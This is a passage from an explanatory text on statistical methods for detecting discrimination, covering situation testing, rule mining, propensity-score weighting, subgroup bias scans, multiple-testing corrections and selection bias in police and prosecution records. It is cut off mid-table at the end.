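Romei and colleagues tested only the review stage, because the file contains nothing about how well applicants spoke or answered questions when they met the interview panel in person. For each rejected proposal led by a woman, they found the eight most similar proposals led by women and the eight most similar led by men, matching on the leader's age, publications and institution, the project's costs and field, and several other characteristics. With a threshold of ten percentage points, they flagged 26% of the rejected proposals led by women in the first programme and 38% in the second.

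Many of these flags are probably due to chance. With k at 8, the test flags a proposal whenever more of the eight men's proposals than of the eight women's passed. If every proposal in the first programme had the same 4.1% chance of passing, whoever led it, about 21% of the women's proposals would still be flagged, according to a rough calculation that treats the neighbours as independent. In the second programme, where 6.6% of all proposals passed, the figure would be about 28%. The actual share flagged was higher than these figures by about five percentage points in the first programme and ten in the second.

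Romei and colleagues trained models to describe the flagged proposals and selected four groups of proposals from the results. They then tested each group with Firth regression, a form of logistic regression that still works when everyone in a category gets the same decision. They needed it because no woman had passed in three of the groups.

| Group | Programme | Women who passed | Men who passed | Difference between the sexes in the regression |
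|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, high spending on young staff, leader with few publications and many co-authors | Without tenure | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | Significant at the 90% level |
| High spending on both young and established researchers | Without tenure | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | Not significant |
| Physical and analytical chemistry, high total cost, leader aged 35 or under | With tenure | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | Significant at the 95% level |
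| Leader aged 32 or under, request for at least €310,000 | With tenure | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | Significant at the 99% level |

Three of the four groups passed the test. Romei and colleagues also found a possible justification in the group that failed. The women in it tended to devote more of their budgets to established researchers, while the call was meant to create jobs for young ones.

The strength of the evidence varies across the three surviving groups. In the chemistry group, only two of 20 proposals passed. If the reviewers had drawn those two at random, both would have been led by men about 19% of the time, and adjusting for other characteristics cannot add much certainty with so few cases. The last group is much larger, and random selection would produce such a lopsided result only about 0.5% of the time. But the researchers found all four groups by searching the same records they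 used to test them, which makes every result look more significant than it is. Testing the groups on a later round of applications would have been fairer.

The best evidence in the study comes from an ordinary logistic regression on all the proposals. In the programme for tenured researchers, women's odds of passing the review were 0.42 times those of men with the same recorded characteristics, a difference significant at the 99% level. In the other programme the difference was not significant. The neighbour comparison suggests that the disparity may be concentrated among younger women who asked for substantial grants. Neither method includes a measure of the proposals' scientific quality, which the reviewers were supposed to judge, so neither can rule out differences in quality as an explanation.

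### Comparing with a counterfactual person

Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same salary, grades or publications. Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here because the woman may have had to overcome more than those men to achieve them. Jose Alvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri tried to answer this objection in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), which they extended in 2025. Their method compares the women most similar to the complainant with the men most similar to her counterfactual, the man she would supposedly have been.

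To construct this man, the analyst needs a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how the protected attribute affects the other characteristics. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the example of a bank that considers only salary and account balance. The calculation has three steps.

1. Use the equations to work out which part of the woman's salary and balance is due to her individual circumstances.
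2. Change her sex to male in the equations.
3. Recalculate her salary and balance, keeping her individual circumstances the same.

For a woman who earns $35,000, the method produces a counterfactual man who earns $50,796 and has a larger balance. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. Even his total is only about $120,000, so the method would be unlikely to flag her. It flags women whom the bank rejected or might reject but whose male counterparts would exceed the threshold.

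The researchers simulated 5,000 applicants to this bank, 1,712 of them women. They also took the grades and test scores of 21,790 real applicants to American law schools and applied an admission rule of their own, based on the entry requirements of a top school. The results for the law school therefore show how the method behaves but are not evidence about any school's decisions. With 15 neighbours in each group and a threshold of zero, the two methods flagged these numbers of people:

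| Data | Protected attribute | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans | Sex | 55 | 288 |
| Law school | Race | 33 | 256 |
| Law school | Sex | 77 | 78 |

In the loan example, the counterfactual method flagged some women whom the ordinary test missed. The women in their comparison groups earned about $86,000 on average, and the bank rejected 92% of them. It also rejected 99% of the men with similar finances, so the ordinary test found no discrimination. The men who resembled the flagged women's counterfactuals earned about $97,000 on average, and the bank rejected only 5% of them.

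The 55 cases from the ordinary test are harder to defend. The simulated bank does not use sex in its decisions, so a man and a woman with identical finances always get the same answer, and a comparison of perfectly matched people would find no gap. The matches were close but imperfect. In the flagged cases, the female neighbours' finances averaged about $224,800, just below the bank's cut-off, while the male neighbours' averaged about $227,900, just above it. Small mismatches like this can produce false flags wherever a decision depends on a sharp cut-off, which is another argument for a strict limit on distance.

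Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested for discrimination on two grounds at once. When they ran the law school test separately for race and for sex, only eight non-white women were flagged on both grounds. When they treated non-white women as a single deprived group and compared them with everyone else, the test flagged 130. For most of these women, race made a large difference but sex alone made almost none, so the separate tests did not flag them on both grounds. According to the paper, EU law recognises only claims that show discrimination on each ground separately.

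A higher count does not make the counterfactual method more accurate. The researchers knew the right equations for the loan data because they had used them to generate it. Nobody knows the equations behind real records, and the analyst has to assume, among other things, that no unrecorded factor affects several of the characteristics at once. Alvarez and Ruggieri want experts and the people affected to agree on a model. They acknowledge that a different model could give different results, and that looking for indirect discrimination in this way can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because the analyst begins by assuming that sex lowers women's salaries.

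Even if the equations are right, the bank may have a good reason to consider salary, because people who earn less may find it harder to repay a loan. The counterfactual test shows how many women the bank turns down because of disadvantages that arose before they applied, but not whether the bank should have to compensate for those disadvantages. Analysts should publish the equations and report the results of both the counterfactual test and the ordinary test, so that readers can see how many flags depend on the assumed effect of sex on salary.

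## Finding the subgroups in which the gap is largest

An average can hide discrimination when the gaps run in opposite directions in different parts of the data. Suppose the invented university kept its acceptance rates in medicine, 25% for men and 15% for women, but reversed the gap in computer science, accepting 45% of women and 35% of men. The average gap within the programmes would be zero. The raw gap would be 12 points, and under the mean-rate calculation the choice of programme would account for all of it, even though women were at a disadvantage in medicine and men in computer science.

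With two programmes, an analyst can look at both. In real data, the affected people may be much harder to guess. Ruggieri and colleagues imagine a lender whose records show no discrimination overall, although older women find it extremely difficult to get a car loan. An analyst who didn't already suspect this would have to examine every combination of sex, age, loan purpose and so on to find it. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) count about a million subgroups in a file with only four characteristics of five values each, if a subgroup may include any selection of each characteristic's values. A fifth such characteristic would raise the number to nearly 29 million.

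Several methods search these subgroups automatically. They differ in what they compare each subgroup with, so two methods can pick out different people from the same records.

### Rule mining

Rule mining applies the ratio from the early work on discrimination to one part of the data at a time. Ruggieri and colleagues call each part a context, for example "applicants who want to buy a used car", and the ratio the extended lift:

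extended lift = deprived group's rejection rate in the context ÷ everyone's rejection rate in the context

A lift of 1 means the group does no worse than average in that subgroup. The analyst lists the groups that might suffer discrimination and chooses a threshold, and the computer returns every rule whose lift reaches the threshold.

Ruggieri and colleagues tried this on the German credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers classed as good or bad credit. One rule concerns skilled workers who owned real estate and had been in their jobs for one to four years. Of all these workers, 20% were in the bad class, but among the women who were married, separated or divorced, 48% were, a lift of 2.39. The rule is based on about 23 such women, 11 of whom were in the bad class.

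The lift is a ratio, so it depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Among customers with no checking account who wanted a used car, 85% of the same category of women were in the good class, compared with 96% of all customers in that group. The lift for the good class was 0.88, which is close to 1, but the women were 4.15 times as likely as the group average to be in the bad class. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define a stricter version of the lift that uses whichever outcome gives the larger ratio.

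The lift is also a poor guide when the deprived group makes up most of the context, because it then compares the group largely with itself. The medicine programme at the invented university rejected 85% of women and 83% of all applicants, so the lift is only 1.02. In computer science, where women are a minority, the lift is 1.14, even though the difference in acceptance rates between men and women is ten points in both programmes.

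Rule mining can sometimes work when the data don't record race. In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 95% of the people from one New York neighbourhood are in the bad credit class, and census data show that 80% of the residents are Black. Even if the other 5% are all Black, 94% of the neighbourhood's Black residents are in the bad class, compared with 25% of people in the city as a whole. This reasoning is sound only if the people in the credit data have the same racial mix as the neighbourhood, and loan applicants may not.

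The main weakness of rule mining is that it produces too many rules. When a rule had to cover at least three customers, the search of the German credit data produced 20 million rules that named a potentially disadvantaged group. Some of the most striking ones depend on very few people. One rule with a lift of 9 concerns 18 customers with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Two of the 18 were in the bad class, and they were the only two aged over 52. If the bank had assigned the two bad ratings at random, those two people would have received them about once in 150 tries. That would be decent evidence for a rule chosen in advance, but many such coincidences will occur among millions of candidates.

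### Propensity scores and a regression tree

People in the same context can still differ in ways that affect the decision. In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) try to remove these differences by combining a nearest-neighbour comparison with propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of belonging to the deprived group. If women are the deprived group, a man with a high score has recorded characteristics that are more common among women. The method has five steps.

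1. Choose characteristics that are related to both group membership and the decision, and discard any that are proxies for the group.
2. Use logistic regression to estimate everyone's propensity score, e.
3. For each person, find the 15 most similar people of either sex.
4. Weight each man among them by e ÷ (1 − e), then subtract the men's weighted rejection rate from the women's ordinary one. The result is the "causal risk difference".
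5. Fit a regression tree to these differences. A regression tree splits people by a series of simple questions into sets with similar values, so it can describe who is most affected.

The invented university shows why the weights take this form. In medicine, 80% of applicants are women, so each man there has a propensity score of 0.8 and a weight of 4. In computer science, each man has a score of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. After weighting, the 200 men in medicine count as 800 and the 800 men in computer science count as 200, which matches how the women are distributed. The men's weighted acceptance rate is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%, ten percentage points above the women's 19%. Using the men's rates as the fair rates gives the same gap. Weighting is more useful when there are too many characteristics to form strata, because the propensity score condenses them into one number.

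Qureshi and colleagues work through a single neighbourhood of seven women, four of whom got the negative decision, and eight men, three of whom did:

unweighted difference = 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196

If every man has a propensity score of 0.5, every weight is 1 and nothing changes. Now suppose the five successful men have scores of 0.8. Each counts four times, so the men's total weight is 3 + 5 × 4 = 23:

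causal risk difference = 4/7 − 3/23 = 0.441

The gap more than doubles because the men who most resembled women were the ones who succeeded. If the successful men had scores of zero, they would drop out of the calculation. The three remaining men all failed, so the difference would become 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429. The same 15 decisions can therefore suggest severe discrimination against women or severe favouritism towards them, depending on how the model scores each man's resemblance to women. A score of exactly zero also means that there are no women with whom those men can be compared.

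### Results for the Adult data, and whether marital status is a proxy

Qureshi and colleagues applied the method to all 48,842 people in the Adult data, again counting a high income as the positive decision. The first important split in the tree was on marital status. The average causal risk difference was 20.2% for women who were single, separated, divorced, widowed or living apart from a spouse, and 27.4% for those among them in clerical work. Married women had an advantage of 1.2%, which rose to 21.1% for those who worked under 34.5 hours a week in clerical, managerial, professional or technical support jobs. An average over all women would have obscured these differences. Weighting reduced the measured discrimination in most of the comparisons, so the unweighted gap tended to overstate it.

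The method could inflate the figures for some women. If all 15 of a woman's neighbours are women, there is no male rejection rate to subtract, so Qureshi and colleagues substitute a share from the whole data set. As the paper words the rule, this is the share of people with the *positive* decision, about a quarter in the Adult data. A rejection rate would be the share with the negative decision, about three-quarters. If a woman's neighbours were all women with low incomes, her difference would be 0.75 under the rule as worded and 0.25 if the rule used the rejection rate. Neither figure comes from comparing her with similar men. The problem is most likely to arise where women are a large majority, as they may be among unmarried clerical workers.

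Marital status is also a questionable characteristic to hold fixed. Qureshi and colleagues discarded the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", as a proxy for sex, but kept marital status as one of the characteristics used to estimate the propensity score. Marital status reveals less than "husband" or "wife" does, but it still carries a lot of information about sex in the Adult data, where 85% of the married people in the four types of job just mentioned were men. Žliobaitė and colleagues left it out of one of their experiments for that reason.

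Marital status is also not a convincing reason for different incomes. Qureshi and colleagues remark that it "intuitively should not affect income", which is an argument against adjusting for it, and US law prohibits lenders from discriminating on that ground. Using marital status to describe a subgroup is much less objectionable. Finding that the gap is largest among unmarried women helps an investigator decide where to look, and does not imply that being unmarried justifies a lower income. An analyst could therefore leave marital status out of the propensity score but include it in the tree, and check whether the 20.2% figure still holds.

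Qureshi and colleagues also tested the method by planting discrimination in three copies of the data. In each copy, they changed the decision from positive to negative for 80% of the successful people in one group, regardless of sex: divorced people in the first, clerical workers in the second, and people with a bachelor's degree in the third. In the divorced and clerical copies, the unweighted difference changed little, while the causal risk difference fell, especially among people with high propensity scores. After the tree split off divorced people or clerical workers, it no longer split them by sex. In the third copy, the distance between the two measures stayed about the same, as one would expect, since education was not among the characteristics related to both sex and income.

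The test therefore shows that the method can avoid attributing to sex a penalty based on something else, but not that it would detect a penalty on women. Testing that would require rejecting some successful women because they were women and checking whether the tree picked them out.

### Scanning for the most anomalous subgroup

A regression tree splits people on one characteristic at a time, so it can miss a subgroup that stands out only when several characteristics are combined. Scanning methods instead score every subgroup and search for the one with the highest score.

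Zhang and Neill's bias scan compares the actual outcomes in a subgroup with a model's own predictions. It looks for the subgroup in which multiplying all the predicted odds by one number, q, would improve the fit most:

score = maximum over q of [ln q × (people with the outcome) − sum of ln(1 − p + qp)]

Here p is each person's predicted probability, and the sum covers everyone in the subgroup. The computer finds the best set of values for one characteristic while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, and repeats this from several starting points. It therefore doesn't need to try all the combinations.

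The scan found no significant bias by race in the COMPAS risk scores, but it found that they underestimated the risk for people with more than five earlier offences, 72% of whom reoffended against a predicted 60%. After Zhang and Neill corrected for earlier offences, the scan picked out 202 women charged with minor offences, of whom 38% were predicted to reoffend but only 21% did. The group's definition includes women with risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not those in between, which suggests that the scan fitted some noise.

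A model can accurately predict decisions that treat groups unequally. Suppose a model predicts a 15% chance of admission for women in medicine at the invented university and 25% for men, and these are the actual admission rates. The bias scan would find no bias in the model, because its predictions match the outcomes.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) changed the baseline to deal with this. Its scan compares a subgroup of the deprived group with the same subgroup of everyone else, for example Black men with other men, and uses the same propensity weights as Qureshi and colleagues. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men and 19% of other men as high risk. Among defendants of both sexes who did not reoffend, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others. The search found a gap of 25 percentage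 points, compared with 22 in the ordinary comparison, so most of the disparity was visible without the search.

Rates like these, the share of people wrongly rated high risk, tend to differ whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose a limit on how much of the difference this can excuse. They compare a subgroup with everybody outside it and flag the subgroup if:

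difference in wrongly rated shares > λ × difference in underlying risk

The scan looks for the subgroup that breaks this limit most significantly. In their example, everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in the other has a 49% chance. A cut-off of 50% rates everyone in the first group as high risk and nobody in the second. Jung and colleagues' risk adjustment would allow this because the risks differ. But the difference in treatment is 100 points and the difference in risk is only two, so λ would have to be at least 50 to allow it. Setting λ to zero allows no difference in treatment, however much the risks differ.

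Choosing λ means judging how bad it is to treat groups unequally compared with making mistakes about individuals. For COMPAS, the disparity between Black and other defendants exceeds the limit if λ is below 3. Menghani and colleagues could nearly eliminate it by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but a separate standard for each race could itself count as disparate treatment.

### Searching among the accepted and the rejected

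Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose a measure that can compare the people accepted with the people rejected. It is the largest difference, over all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one set and its share of the other. For the invented university, several subgroups have these values:

| Subgroup | Share of the accepted | Share of the rejected | Difference |
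|---|---|---|---|
| All medicine applicants | 28.3% | 59.3% | 31.0 points |
| Women in medicine | 20.0% | 48.6% | 28.6 points |
| All women | 31.7% | 57.9% | 26.2 points |
| Women in computer science | 11.7% | 9.3% | 2.4 points, in their favour |

If the search can use both sex and programme, it finds the largest difference among medicine applicants of both sexes, because medicine is harder to enter. Women in computer science appear to do well, although men there are ten points ahead of them. The measure does not hold the explanatory attributes fixed, so the search finds the people who fare worst overall, whatever the reason. Němeček and colleagues normally limit the search to protected attributes such as sex, age and race. An analyst who wants a conditional gap could run the search separately within each programme.

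The measure gives small subgroups little weight, as does Wachter and colleagues' disparity, which is the same difference in shares. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measure always selects the same subgroup as an older one, which multiplies a subgroup's size by the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If 20 of the 2,000 applicants belonged to a small minority and the university rejected them all, the difference in shares would be only 1.4 points, and a search for the largest difference would almost certainly select another subgroup.

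The measure needs relatively little data because the number of records required grows in proportion to the number of attributes, rather than exponentially, as it does for many other ways of comparing two populations. But the guarantee on its accuracy is loose. With 14 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each set, the formula in the 2025 paper allows the true maximum to exceed the measured one by about 16 percentage points. In tests on US census data with up to five billion possible subgroups, the search nearly always found the best one within ten minutes, and the measure's estimates stabilised with far fewer records than most alternatives needed.

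The recent method closest to the conditional gap is differential subgroup discovery. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, compare the two groups with each other inside the same subgroup, and look for the subgroup that maximises:

size × difference between the two groups − penalty for dependence on other characteristics

Size here depends on both groups, so a subgroup with many men and hardly any women scores poorly. In one example, people aged 45 to 70 within a certain range of education have about the same incomes as the whole population. A search for unusual incomes would miss them, but the men among them earn considerably more than the women.

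The penalty discourages subgroups in which other characteristics still predict the outcome. If age and working hours do not affect income within a subgroup, they cannot explain a difference in income between its men and women. Xu and Vreeken prove that the difference can then be read as a direct effect of group membership, provided that the data include everything relevant. In practice, the outcome's dependence on other characteristics is estimated, and the estimate is rarely exactly zero. Xu and Vreeken describe the subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation. The method finds only one subgroup at a time.

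### False discoveries

Even if nobody discriminated, testing 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, as can testing 1,000 individual rejections. The subgroup with the largest measured gap is also the one whose gap is most likely to be partly due to chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 subgroups must then be significant at the 0.005% level, which requires a z of about 4.1 instead of 2. For a subgroup of 50 men and 50 women with acceptance rates around 30%, the smallest significant gap rises from 18 points to 37. The correction is too strict when subgroups overlap heavily, because their results are not independent. With millions of rules, almost no gap would be significant.

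Scanning methods usually repeat the entire search on artificial data instead. Zhang and Neill generate new outcomes from the model's predictions, so any bias the scan finds in them must be due to chance. They scan many such data sets and compare the real score with the highest score from each. If fewer than 5% of the artificial data sets produce a score at least as high as the real one, the real subgroup is significant. This comparison allows for the number of subgroups and their overlap. Boxer and colleagues use a permutation test in a similar way, though they warn that such tests can be conservative and that a poor model of the expected outcomes may cause the scan to miss real bias.

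A significant subgroup may still have an exaggerated gap. The safest way to measure it is on records that played no part in the search:

1. Divide the records at random into two halves.
2. Search one half and write down the exact description of the subgroup.
3. Measure the gap for that subgroup alone in the other half, and test it at the ordinary 5% level.

When Zhang and Neill searched one half of their data for biased subgroups and checked them in the other half, the significant subgroups showed bias in the same direction, but less of it. The estimate from the second half is the one to report. A random split cannot reveal errors that affect the whole dataset, so decisions from a later year are a better check if they are available.

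### Thresholds that adjust to sample size

Many audits still compare each gap with a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points, whatever the size of the subgroup. Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), argues that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. It includes a test that adjusts to the amount of data, first published in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025).

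The test compares a subgroup's acceptance rate with that of everyone outside it. If there are at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections both inside and outside the subgroup, it uses a standard large-sample test much like the z calculation for the raw gap. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every acceptance rate as equally plausible and then updates using the decisions. A computer draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates and finds the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. The test flags the subgroup only if that range excludes zero.

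The calculation shows how large a subgroup must be before an audit can flag it. If an institution rejects 30% of people overall, a subgroup of ten needs at least six rejections to be flagged. At an overall rate of 50%, it needs nine. If the institution rejects 90% of people, even a subgroup that it rejects entirely must have at least 35 members. The invented university rejects 70%, so a subgroup there would need about ten applicants, all rejected. The 2025 discrepancy search accepted any subgroup of ten or more, a minimum that would be far too low for a very selective employer.

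Ferrara and colleagues tried the test on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, training a new model on each of 20 random splits. For one small subgroup in COMPAS, a ten-point threshold signalled discrimination in roughly half the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence. For a large subgroup in Adult, the gap stayed below ten points but was clearly not due to chance.

The adjustment for size does not correct for the number of subgroups. Ferrara and colleagues test each one at the 5% level, so an analyst who tests many subgroups also needs one of the corrections above. Any correction raises the minimum size further, which excludes the smallest minorities first. A subgroup of eight rejected applicants may have suffered serious discrimination that no test on one year's records could detect. The analyst can combine several years of decisions or merge similar categories, although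 merging may dilute the gap. If neither is possible, the audit should list the subgroup as too small to assess, so that readers don't mistake the lack of a flag for evidence of fair treatment.

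## What must be assumed before a gap shows discrimination

A statistically significant gap can still have a cause other than discrimination. The ten-point gap in each programme at the invented university shows discrimination only because the men and women who apply are, by stipulation, equally capable. With real data, an analyst has to rely on four assumptions instead.

| Assumption | What it means in a decision record | Signs that it fails | Effect on the result |
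|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorability | Nothing missing from the file both differs between the groups and affects the decision | None in the data. The analyst has to find out what else the decision-maker saw | Overstates discrimination if the missing item helps applicants and is more common in the favoured group, understates it if more common in the deprived group |
| Overlap | Every kind of person compared occurs in both groups | Strata with only one group, or propensity scores near 0 or 1 | Can go either way, depending on how the analyst fills the empty places |
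| Accurate measurement | The columns match what the decision-maker saw | Two sources disagree about the same item | Random errors in an explanatory attribute move the conditional gap towards the raw gap |
| Unfiltered record | Earlier discrimination did not affect who is in the file | One group's members had to meet a higher standard to get into the file | Usually hides discrimination |

### From a conditional gap to a causal effect

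Each applicant has two potential decisions, one if the decision-maker believes they are a man and one if the decision-maker believes they are a woman. Ignorability is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, these potential decisions don't depend on which group a person belongs to. If this holds, the men's acceptance rate in computer science shows what the women's rate there would have been if the university had believed they were men.

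Gaebler and colleagues prove that ignorability and overlap together are enough to turn conditional gaps into a causal effect:

causal effect = sum over strata of (stratum's share of everyone in the record) × (F − D)

Each programme at the university has half the applicants and a ten-point gap, so the effect is ten points. The standard error combines those of the strata:

standard error = √{sum over strata of share² × [F(1 − F)/n<sub>F</sub> + D(1 − D)/n<sub>D</sub>]}

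The standard error for the university is 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 5 to 15 points. This interval allows for chance but not for a failure of ignorability. Gaebler and colleagues show the difference by simulating prosecutors whose decisions depend on a suspect's race, criminal history and arrest report. When the analyst had all three, about 95% of the intervals contained the true effect. Without the arrest reports, only 1% to 30% did, depending on the settings. The estimates were too low because the simulated Black suspects were less often involved in crime, and the missing reports would have partly revealed this.

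Overlap is easier to check, because the analyst can look for strata with only one group. If police arrested only Black people for some offence, there would be no cases showing how prosecutors treat white people accused of it. A regression would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other offences. Leaving such cases out is safer, as with one-sex strata.

### Errors in the recorded characteristics

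Suppose the invented university's clerks recorded the wrong programme for 10% of applicants, at random. The file would then list 260 men under medicine, 80 of whom had really applied to computer science, which is easier to get into. Of the 740 women listed under medicine, only 20 would have applied to computer science. The measured gap would be 15.6 points in both programmes instead of ten. If the university had treated the sexes alike, accepting 20% of applicants in medicine and 40% in computer science, the same errors would have produced a gap of 5.6 points.

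Errors that affect one group more can do the opposite. If the clerks often failed to enter women's qualifications, well-qualified women would be matched with less qualified men, and the measured gap would understate discrimination. Random errors in the decision column also shrink the measured gap. If 5% of decisions were recorded wrongly, a ten-point gap would appear as nine points.

The analyst needs the information the decision-maker had, even if it was false. If an admissions committee relies on a transcript with a mistaken grade, a study of the committee should hold that mistaken grade fixed.

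### When the raw gap is itself a causal effect

In some circumstances an analyst can estimate a causal effect without holding anything fixed. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, prove that the raw gap equals the total causal effect of group membership under these conditions:

- no other characteristic in the data influences group membership;
- the unrecorded factors behind the different columns are independent of one another;
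- causes never run in a circle.

They also choose to count all of this effect as discriminatory, including any part that works through other characteristics. At the invented university, the total effect of sex would be 22 points, because it includes the effect of sex on the choice of programme. The ten-point conditional gap would be the effect of sex on the decision once people had applied.

The conditions are more plausible for sex than for race. Parents pass on both race and wealth, so the factors that determine a person's race are not independent of those that determine their schooling. Even for sex, the result can fail in data on applicants alone. If women applied only when they were exceptionally well qualified, the raw gap among applicants would understate the effect of sex on admission.

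### Records that earlier decisions have filtered

This problem is severe in police records, because they usually describe only the people officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that this selection can hide discrimination in what officers do after a stop.

Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 Black people in identical circumstances. In each group, 20 people seem to be committing a serious offence, and officers stop all of them. Of the other 80 in each group, officers stop none of the white people and 40 of the Black people. After a stop, officers use force in half of the serious cases and a tenth of the minor ones, whatever the person's race.

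| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped in serious cases | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped in minor cases | 0 | 40 |
| Force used in serious cases | 10 | 10 |
| Force used in minor cases | 0 | 4 |
| Force as a share of stops | 50% | 23% |
| Force as a share of people seen | 10% | 14% |

Officers used force against four Black people whom they would not have stopped if those people had been white. Yet an analyst with only the records of stops would conclude that officers were biased against white people.

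Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white:

extra force per minority stop = (minority rate − white rate) + ρ × white rate

In the example ρ is 40/60, so the result is 23.3% − 50% + 33.3% = 6.7%, or four of the 60 stops. The correction depends on four assumptions:

- the records include every use of force;
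- officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority;
- force is at least as likely in cases where officers would stop anyone as in cases where they stop only minorities;
- officers meet white and minority civilians in similar circumstances, after allowing for the recorded characteristics.

The researchers applied this correction to about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The ordinary comparison implied that about 10% of these incidents would not have happened if the person had been white, but the corrected figure was 39%.

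The correction needs a value for ρ, which the records can hardly narrow down. Knox and colleagues took values of 0.32 for Black pedestrians and 0.35 for Hispanic pedestrians from an earlier study of New York stops. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, later reported that a coding error had applied 0.35 to both groups in some of the estimates, which changed the figures for Black pedestrians slightly. The choice of ρ matters more than that error, because about three-quarters of the roughly 307,000 incidents that Knox and colleagues attribute to discrimination come from the correction, and the rest from the difference visible in the records. The direction of the bias that the correction addresses is therefore more certain than its size.

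Knox and colleagues propose using roadside cameras to count the drivers whom officers saw but did not stop, so that researchers could calculate how often officers used force as a share of all the drivers they saw. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, also find that ignoring how officers choose whom to stop may severely understate racial disparities in police violence. They recommend measuring the effect of race as a ratio of risks, because estimating it requires weaker assumptions than estimating the average effect that Knox and colleagues use.

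### Studying a later decision on its own

Gaebler and colleagues reply that a filtered record can still reveal discrimination in a later decision, if the analyst specifies whose decision it is. The timing rule that separates confounders from mediators applies here too. In a study of the prosecutor, group membership means race as the prosecutor perceives it when reading the file. That happens after the arrest, so the prosecutor's perception can't have influenced who is in the record.

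Measuring discrimination in a later decision, such as a prosecutor's decision after an arrest, requires subset ignorability, which is ignorability only among the people who reached that decision. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, how the prosecutor would decide if they perceived the suspect as one race or another must not depend on the race they actually perceive. The analyst doesn't need to know why the officer arrested these people and not others. A stronger condition, sequential ignorability, would also require the prosecutor's file to account for racial differences in the circumstances behind the arrests. The file could rarely do that, because it contains the officer's report rather than the behaviour the officer saw.

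Biased arrests can still distort the result if they leave a difference between groups that the prosecutor can see and the analyst can't. For example, if officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, fair prosecutors who read that evidence would drop more of the Black suspects' cases. An analyst who has only the charge could then mistake prosecutors who are biased against Black suspects for fair ones. Giving the analyst the evidence would solve this problem, so Gaebler and colleagues treat selection by arrest as a form of omitted-variable bias.

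Their measure is narrower than Knox and colleagues'. In the invented police example, officers used force equally often in serious stops of Black and white people, so the result of zero is correct for the effect of race on force after those stops. Overlap fails for minor stops because officers made none of white people. But the result leaves out the four Black people whom officers should not have stopped at all.

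The reply is strongest when different people make the two decisions. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the use of force is a difficult case, since the same officer often makes both decisions and it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing between them. They also point out that any starting point leaves out earlier decisions. A study that begins when officers see someone omits the decision to patrol that neighbourhood, which may have depended on who lives there.

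### The charging decisions of one prosecutor's office

Gaebler and colleagues used this approach to study felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They compared 25,918 cases by race and 34,871 by sex. The county's records did not separate Hispanic from non-Hispanic white people, so the researchers inferred ethnicity from surnames, which may have introduced measurement error. They held fixed the alleged offences, criminal history, place and time, whether a weapon or gang was involved, and several other characteristics. Propensity scores were mostly far from 0 and 1, so overlap was not a serious concern.

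| Comparison | Share charged | Raw difference | Difference after adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 51% and 45% | 6 points | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Black and white people | 51% and 50% | 1 point | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |

Prosecutors were slightly more likely to charge men than similar women, and about equally likely to charge similar Black and white suspects. The model predicted charging decisions well, ranking a case that led to charges above one that did not 86% of the time. But the file lacked some information that prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably did not hold exactly.

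Equal treatment at this stage also does not make the whole process fair, because prosecutors who treat every case alike will pass on any bias in who gets arrested. Prosecutors charged 46% of the 1,637 alleged drug possession cases in the data, with nearly identical rates for Black and white suspects. Yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

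### How strong a missing characteristic would have to be

Nobody can show that a dataset contains every relevant characteristic, but an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how important a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion.

The computer science programme at the invented university accepted 45% of men and 35% of women. Suppose we no longer assume that the applicants are equally capable, and the file omits whether they already have a degree. A degree raises the chance of acceptance from 20% to 60% for both sexes, and 62.5% of the men have one, compared with 37.5% of the women.

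| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 500 | 300 | 60% |
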